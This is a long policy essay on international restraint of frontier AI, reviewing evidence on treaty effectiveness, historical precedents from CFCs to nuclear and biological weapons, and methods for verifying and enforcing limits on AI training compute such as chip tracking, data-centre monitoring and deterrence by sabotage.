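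The leading powers could certainly ignore a shared laboratory, although it might still produce inspectors and safety tests that a later agreement could use. They couldn't ignore an embargo on chip-making equipment or memory, but they could probably prevent it. Washington could offer one supplier a better trade deal and threaten to stop defending another. The states with the most leverage are among those that depend most on American protection, and the coalition would fail as soon as an essential member gave in.

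Two changes would make the pressure more believable. A participation clause could delay any restriction until the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all signed, so that none of them faced Washington alone. The coalition could also ask for less, since by Barrett's reasoning a small demand needs only a small penalty. A threat to delay some equipment deliveries might persuade two governments to test inspection methods in each other's data centres, though it would hardly persuade them to give up superintelligence.

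## What happened when states and scientists tried to restrain other dangerous technologies?

A coalition that wants Washington and Beijing to limit AI can look at how earlier limits on other technologies fared. States have signed treaties on technologies from refrigerants to nerve gas, and scientists have sometimes tried to stop their own research. The largest study of treaties is discouraging: *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022).

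### How often treaties work

Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, which left 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. The studies measured things as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted every estimate to a common scale:

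z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A z well above zero means good evidence of an effect in the intended direction.

Treaties on trade and finance had clearly positive effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, as the studies linked it to more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

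In treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This seems to weaken the case for proposals that start with transparency, such as the staged version of MIRI's treaty. But transparency may matter more for AI, because a company that sees a rival speeding up has a strong reason to respond, while a government that learns of human rights abuses abroad usually loses nothing by ignoring them. The link between enforcement and better results is also only a correlation, and governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

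Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seem to do better than very large ones. An agreement between the United States and China would at least have that advantage. Treaties' effects were also largest around the time of signing. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of entry into force found none. Hoffman and Poirier think this may show that negotiating changes behaviour, but it could also mean that governments sign once they have already decided to change.

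A drawback of the common scale is that z reflects both the size of an effect and the precision of the study. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, would score 4, while one that cut it by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points, would score only 1.5. An average for a whole field can also hide a great success within it.

Researchers also disagree about how to separate a treaty's effect from the character of the countries that join it. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that this problem had inflated the apparent effect of a finance agreement in which countries promise the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and also make them more likely to keep their promises. When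 they compared members with similar non-members, the effect was close to Simmons's original estimate. Von Stein's objection still matters for Hoffman's results because it applies to the kind of treaty that did best in them.

### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the environmental treaty most often called a success, restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

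American companies were the first to give up CFCs in sprays. Johnson Wax announced the change in 1975, other brands followed, and the US government then banned most CFC sprays. European governments rejected this approach, and their producers carried on. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market by acting alone. AI companies fear a similar loss if they slow down first.

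DuPont, the largest producer, resisted further limits for a decade. Its chemists had identified replacements by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and the company stopped funding the research. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont began to expect strict American rules. CFCs were also no longer very profitable. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer rivals could make them, but customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986. A year later, governments agreed to halve production by about the end of the century, and they later replaced this with a full phase-out.

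The main rival explanation for Montreal's success is that the treaty required the most important countries to do what was in their interest anyway. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, shows that the United States expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if nobody else did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence for other countries is less clear. Murdoch and Sandler found in 1997 that early cuts rose with national income, as one would expect if each country had pursued its own interest. Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good?*, objected that most of the data were estimates that overstated the cuts, and that the pattern did not hold in figures the countries had reported themselves. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*,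 replied that governments at the time had acted on the data Wagner rejected.

The treaty probably made the most difference in developing countries, where CFC use was growing. It restricted trade with non-members, and from 1990 richer members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. Without those measures, production might have moved elsewhere.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report what they make and trade, and scientists can check those reports by sampling the air. This is how they discovered unexpected emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 that occurred between 2012 and 2017. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* says these emissions probably came from illegal production and attributes about 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities cracked down.

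The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) reports that countries have phased out over 99% of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol controls. It expects ozone to return to 1980 levels by 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery may take longer because the treaty lets companies use the chemicals as ingredients for making others. Negotiators allowed this because they expected the use to shrink and very little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study published in April that found this use had grown by 163% since 2000. The leaks could delay recovery by about seven years. The Antarctic hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that government scientists blame unusual weather and still consider the long-term recovery on track.

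### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, usually gets the credit.

Ireland had proposed the idea behind the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a decade earlier, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text and gave up very little. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power, and the five states that already had the bomb made a vague promise to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

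Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members are not diverting nuclear material. For two decades they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and they missed a large secret programme in Iraq that came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then asked for wider powers, and many members, though not all, have granted them.

Helm and Sprinz score treaties from 0 for no effect to 1 for a perfect result, and the score here depends heavily on Kennedy's forecast. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while a perfect treaty would have left only the five nuclear powers of 1968. If there would have been 20 today without the treaty, its score is (9 − 20) ÷ (5 − 20), or 0.73. If there would have been 12, the score is 0.43, and if there would still have been nine, it is zero.

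Twenty nuclear powers is probably too high an estimate. Kennedy was talking about what might happen if diplomacy failed, and such forecasts were based largely on which countries could build a bomb, many of which didn't want one. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that countries with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They still found that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

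The treaty probably helped, but two superpowers backed it, and both wanted other countries not to acquire the weapons and could put pressure on those that did. No outside power has that kind of leverage over the United States and China.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the stronger record of the two. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stockpiles. A worldwide ban followed in 1993. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 international inspectors confirmed that the last of these had been destroyed. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts the convention as one of only two major post-war agreements outside nuclear arms control that required verification. The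 other, on conventional forces in Europe, has since collapsed.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over its declared stockpile but kept some weapons back, and its forces used chemical weapons again, attacking civilians who had no masks or protective suits. This fits the main rival explanation, that major armies gave up gas because it is of little use against soldiers who have that equipment.

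In 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or keeping such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then expanded its own programme. A network of institutes called Biopreparat, which posed as civilian research, worked with the military on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described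 the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Ken Alibek, once deputy director of the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly developing biological weapons too. Nixon had in fact ended the American offensive program, but the Soviets could not verify this and largely doubted it. If a company quietly slows its AI research, its rivals could doubt it for the same reason.

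Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, from April 2026, predicts that consensus on any new obligations will be difficult.

### Scientists who paused their own work

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment that would have inserted DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. By July 1974 the technique, *recombinant DNA*, had become much easier, and Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments required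 weakened bacteria and more secure laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants the next year.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but scientists seem to have kept to it. The field was small, most of its members depended on public grants, and they were giving up only a few months of work. Commercial pressure came soon afterwards. In 1977 a University of California group that was racing others to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had approved it.

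No known disaster followed, but this is little evidence that the precautions worked, because later experiments suggested that the danger had been small to begin with. The institutes relaxed their rules within a few years. The meeting's agenda also excluded biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting to use the same methods in its secret weapons programme.

Scientists have found it harder to restrain heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but had not warned publicly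 about them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists proposed that countries pledge to allow no births from gene-edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Governments never agreed on a joint moratorium, but a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using such embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions. The only confirmed births are a pair of twins and a third child from the same project.

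This restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because editing embryos is still unreliable and most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can have their embryos screened instead. Restraint will be harder to maintain if editing starts to work well, and investors are already interested. In May 2025 three professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium. By the end of that year several American start-ups were pursuing the technology, and one, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. It says it will do the safety research first.

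### Mirror life

The most recent attempt concerns *mirror bacteria*, which nobody can yet build. Proteins and DNA could in principle exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one version of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Researchers think building one would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

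Those scientists gave up a research goal, but probably not much else. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in a whole mirror organism. It is hard to decide where research should stop, because some of the same tools would help make both the molecules and the organism. The scientists behind the warning want funders to refuse to fund work on the key enabling technologies as well.

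The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one immunologist criticized the warning for saying too little about how immune systems might respond and about the many drugs that could help.

Support has grown since then, but mostly in the form of statements. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes one from a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's anniversary, which said nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. But Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A biosecurity expert told the magazine he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommends an international code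 of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a first step towards stronger measures.

In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that further progress could widen the range of people who might try, according to BBC Science Focus. Mirror life still seems the easiest of these technologies to stop, since no business depends on it.

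### When members leave

Canada, Norway and a network of campaigners brought about the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and middle powers might try to do the same for AI. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled landmines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half in the first 15 years, although they have risen again with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

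In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and by the end of February 2026 all five were out. Each borders Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for this. These countries still believed that landmines kill civilians, but once they thought a hostile neighbour might invade, they were no longer willing to go without a weapon that it had kept.

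New START, the agreement between the two largest nuclear powers, ended differently. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet, President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year. President Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, then told the *New York Times* in January 2026, "if it expires, it expires."

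New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not responded to Russia's offer to keep observing the limits, and wants a new treaty instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. China makes a replacement harder because it has never accepted a limit and its arsenal is growing. The Pentagon estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads and will have 1,000 by 2030. An AI agreement between two countries could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

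No country has left the Montreal Protocol. Once factories had switched to other chemicals, hardly anyone wanted CFCs back, whereas the countries that gave up landmines still had a use for them.

### The cases nobody counts

These cases are a poor sample of past attempts at restraint. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years and renounced shells that spread poison gas. Both measures had failed by the end of the First World War, and they seldom come up in discussions of AI. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 slowed battleship building, but navies competed in cruisers instead, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

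Proposals for AI tend to borrow from institutions that survived. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists some favourite models, including the nuclear inspectorate, the UN's civil aviation agency and its climate panel. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks for lessons in existing international agreements, which leaves out technologies on which governments never agreed. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts at restraint worked, and historians wrote about 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Readers would find 16 of each and conclude that restraint works half the time.

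There is also a bias in the other direction, because successful restraint often goes unrecorded. Laboratories rarely announce that they have decided against a dangerous project, and a general staff that quietly turns down a weapon leaves at most a memo in an archive. In 2014 the political scientist Nicholas Miller noticed a similar bias in the record of sanctions against nuclear programmes. Sanctions seem to fail often, but the states most afraid of American sanctions never start a programme, so their restraint isn't counted as a success.

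Nobody knows which of these biases is larger, so precedents are a bad guide to the odds of an AI agreement. They are more useful for finding out what made restraint easy or hard in each case, and whether AI is similar.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Substitute | Commercial value when limits began | Visibility | Who could make it | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Other chemicals, at a higher price | Large sales, thin profits | Leaks show up in the air | A modest number of chemical companies | Decades |
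| Nuclear weapons | Protection by an ally | None for the weapons | Large plants; tests shake the ground | Few states | Years to build |
| Chemical weapons | Conventional weapons | Little for the weapons | Stockpiles are hard to hide, small batches easy | Most industrial states | Slow |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear or conventional weapons | None for the weapons | Very low | Many laboratories | Slow at first, now faster |
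| Recombinant DNA | Waiting a few months | Great, but still to come | Mostly through published papers | A small research field | Fast |
| Heritable editing | Embryo screening | Speculative | Low until someone announces a birth | Many fertility laboratories | Slow, with sudden advances |
| Mirror life | Mirror molecules | None | Low | Nobody yet | 10 to 30 years away |
| Frontier AI | Existing models and narrower tools | Very great, and growing | Data centres are visible, their work is not | A few companies | Months |

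The small number of producers looks like the most promising feature of AI for restraint. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they depend on even fewer chipmakers, so a limit would have to bind fewer organisations than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But a model is easier to steal than a CFC factory, because anyone who copies its weights has the whole product. The number of producers could also rise quickly as training gets cheaper.

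Finding a substitute for AI is a bigger problem. DuPont's new chemicals cooled refrigerators about as well as CFCs, because the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer was only a side effect. But much of the danger from AI comes from the same abilities that customers pay for. An agent that can run a company's computer systems for a week without supervision is valuable and risky for the same reason. Tool AI might replace agents for some purposes, such as designing drugs, but many customers would notice the difference.

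DuPont's history suggests how a company might come to support a limit. The substitutes were not ready when the campaign began, and DuPont had stopped working on them because there was no market. The threat of regulation then created a market. If governments required strong evidence of safety before a company could train or sell a frontier model, the developer best at producing that evidence would gain an advantage over its rivals and might lobby for the rule. Other companies would suspect its motives, as European chemical producers suspected DuPont's.

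Comparing commercial value gives much less reason for optimism about AI. Most of the successful cases involved technologies that made little money or had not made any yet. CFCs were the main exception, and even they were a small, barely profitable part of the chemical industry. AI companies have invested enormous sums in training better models, and their governments expect military advantages too. Renewed interest in editing embryos shows that investors can challenge a scientific norm even when the profits are distant.

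The clearest difference between the ozone treaty and the biological weapons ban is how easily outsiders could detect violations. Scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air without anyone's permission, but outsiders could not tell what Biopreparat was doing inside its buildings. AI falls somewhere between the two. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and governments are reluctant to let foreign inspectors in to find out.

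The last round of talks on the Montreal Protocol took about nine months, which is fast for a treaty, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles in that time. The negotiators also reached agreement 13 years after the first warning about the ozone layer. To respond to later discoveries, they allowed a large majority of members to vote for faster cuts to chemicals already in the treaty. Such a change binds every member without another round of ratification. An AI agreement would need a process at least as quick, since better training methods would soon make any fixed limit on computation too loose.

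## Could an agreement on AI be verified and enforced?

A government that is keeping an AI agreement may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, because they would see more than they need to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has ruined many attempts at arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal, and often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

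In a simplified version of their model, a state keeps its promise if

chance that inspectors catch cheating × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating

Suppose, using invented figures, that the deal is worth 10 to a state that expects to gain 6 by cheating. Inspectors then need at least a 60% chance of catching the state if it cheats. If the most intrusive inspection the state can safely allow gives them only a 40% chance, the two sides can't reach a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. An inspection method that raised the chance to 70% without exposing more secrets would make the deal possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection exposed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

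Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Technology can help by letting states check compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a ship that took years to build in an open yard. Satellites later let states monitor missile silos without inspections too. Mobile missiles could evade satellites, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept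 them itself. The final version relied partly on a sensor at a Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. The INF case is also consistent with an older explanation, that domestic politics is the main obstacle. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence rather than vital secrets.

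Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on battleships. The interwar powers failed to limit air forces because factories that built airliners could also build bombers. Similarly, the same AI chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Inspecting a data centre could also expose secret training methods, customers' data and military work. However, private companies own most large data centres, and inspecting a company's building usually exposes less than inspecting a military base.

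### Where are the chips?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Under this system, which governments could start immediately, owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

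A less intrusive method would have each chip prove its location by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's request cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies could make another device reply in its place, so the method needs chips with better security.

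New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Older chips are harder to track. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to particular data centres. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a thorough search to leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

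Chip smuggling into China shows how well tracking works when one side is trying to defeat it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Under a joint agreement, the Chinese government would have to declare those chips, which might make them easier to find, but it could declare most of them and hide the rest.

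### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors can already confirm that chips are switched off, but checking what chips in use are computing is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, because these move around and armies want to keep them secret.

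One approach limits how fast data can flow between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its adjustable values, whereas chips that answer questions mostly send text. Suppose a model has a trillion values of one byte each, and inspectors limit each group of chips to 10 megabytes a second. Sending one full update would take about 28 hours, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands of updates. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. It would be less effective if developers learned to compress the updates or exchange them rarely.

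Inspectors could also make data centres keep records of their work and rerun a random sample. Suppose a forbidden training run consists of 5,000 blocks of work disguised as something else, and inspectors rerun one block in every 1,000. The chance that they miss every forbidden block is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Inspectors therefore need to rerun very little, but they have to use computers that both sides trust, because otherwise they might steal the company's secrets.

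The system that Harack and colleagues describe is meant to solve this problem:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a *cryptographic commitment* for each piece of data. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
2. The data centre's owner later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
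3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

Like the INF sensor, this would show whether a violation had occurred without revealing much else. Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the codes, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Devices on the data centre's network could do this instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one that would record all traffic in and out of a group of chips but would not help find undeclared chips.

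| Task | Ready now | Needs research | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate declared chips | Visits, counts and cameras | Chips that prove their own location | Several years for new chips to spread |
| Check what chips do | Confirming that they are off | Network devices | Perhaps several months |
| | | Tamper-proof processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test |
| | | A neutral data centre and the full system | A few years |
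| Find hidden sites | Satellite images of large sites, sales records, informants | Ways to find small sites | No estimate |

These times assume that governments work hard on the problem. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

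### Are there any hidden projects?

Observers can identify large data centres by their cooling equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate a site's power consumption, and from that its compute.

The method works down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

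A state trying to hide a data centre could make it even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre. A state could also split 100,000 chips among 100 ordinary-looking buildings, if training across many sites works well enough.

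Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective, since a large project needs many skilled staff. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its huge biological weapons programme until a scientist defected.

### How much could a hidden project do?

Some chips would probably escape any search. The time they would need for a training run is

time = computation in the run ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

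The estimate below uses these inputs:

- **World stock:** 20 million chips, close to the total that Koopmanschap and Barten use, with every chip counted as one H100.
- **Useful speed:** 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.
- **Size of the run:** 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 took.
- **Better methods:** the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, roughly its recent pace.

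A legal project with a million chips would finish this run in 29 days. The hidden shares in the table are assumptions. The largest, 1.5%, is the share that AI 2040 predicts a search would miss.

| Share hidden | Chips | Today's methods | Methods one year better | Methods two years better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 10 months | 3 months | 1 month |
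| 1.5% | 300,000 | 3 months | 1 month | 11 days |

With 0.1% of the world's chips, the hidden project takes four years, 50 times as long as the legal one. It would finish sooner if it first waited a year for better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the run would then take 16 months, and the project would finish after about 28 months in total. This is why MIRI's draft also bans some research. If such a ban slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the run would take 32 months after the year's wait.

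The table makes hidden projects look more dangerous than they probably are, because one training run would fall far short of producing superintelligence. Developers also need chips for experiments, and a secret project would have few to spare. This is partly why AI 2040 estimates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A stricter limit is also harder to verify. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs that reach 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in 29 days in a building indistinguishable from a supermarket in satellite images. The draft would therefore monitor even groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. Verification at that scale depends almost entirely on tracking the chips before anyone can hide them.

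### What would happen to a cheat?

Detection deters cheating only if it leads to penalties. Besides sanctions, MIRI's draft relies on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Cutting off chips would hurt a country that was just starting to build data centres, but one with a large hidden stock of chips could carry on for years.

The suppliers would also have to act together. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that ten countries promised in November to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The ten include South Korea, which makes most of the fast memory, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. The accord treats China more as a threat than as a partner, but a joint agreement would need China's help to stop smuggling.

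Punishing the United States or China would be much harder, because the punishment would mostly have to come from the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. The same threat could help hold China to a deal. But China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need.

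A violator could also lose the benefits of membership, such as new chips and access to other members' AI. One existing proposal, listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, is for chips that need a regularly renewed licence. If licences lasted 30 days, a government caught cheating would lose the use of its licensed chips within a month. This is a milder version of mutually assured compute destruction, since nobody would have to attack anything. However, it would shut down hospitals' and banks' AI services while the hidden chips, which have no such licences, kept running.

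### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, set out a harsher idea, deterrence through sabotage, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance, and because each side expects this, neither should try. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* and think it already describes the position states are in, with or without a treaty.

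Sabotage could start with spying and cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres or their power plants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance what they would respond to, and to build data centres away from cities, so that the threat of sabotage is less likely to cause a war.

Escalation remains a danger, because a government that lost a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might well strike back, and it could mistake an attack on its power plants for the start of a larger war. A cyberattack is less provocative, but the damage doesn't last as long. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. AI developers could recover even faster if they had kept a clean copy of the model.

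It is also unclear when a state should strike. AI improves by degrees, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. But if it acts on suspicion, it will often be wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious sites contain forbidden projects, and that intelligence analysts correctly flag 90% of those but also flag 5% of the harmless sites. They would flag 18 real projects and 49 harmless sites, so a strike on a flagged site would hit the wrong target nearly three times out of four. The risk of such mistakes is a good reason to send inspectors first.

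The threat of sabotage would also make inspections harder to agree on, because it worsens the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A register of data centres would give an attacker a list of targets, and a government that feared attack would have a reason to bury its chips or scatter them.

### What counts as too dangerous?

Even with perfect inspections, governments would still have to decide how much computation to allow in training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount. All four come from people who want strict controls on AI, but their limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000, with one at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Two of the proposals would forbid a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while the other two would allow it with a licence.

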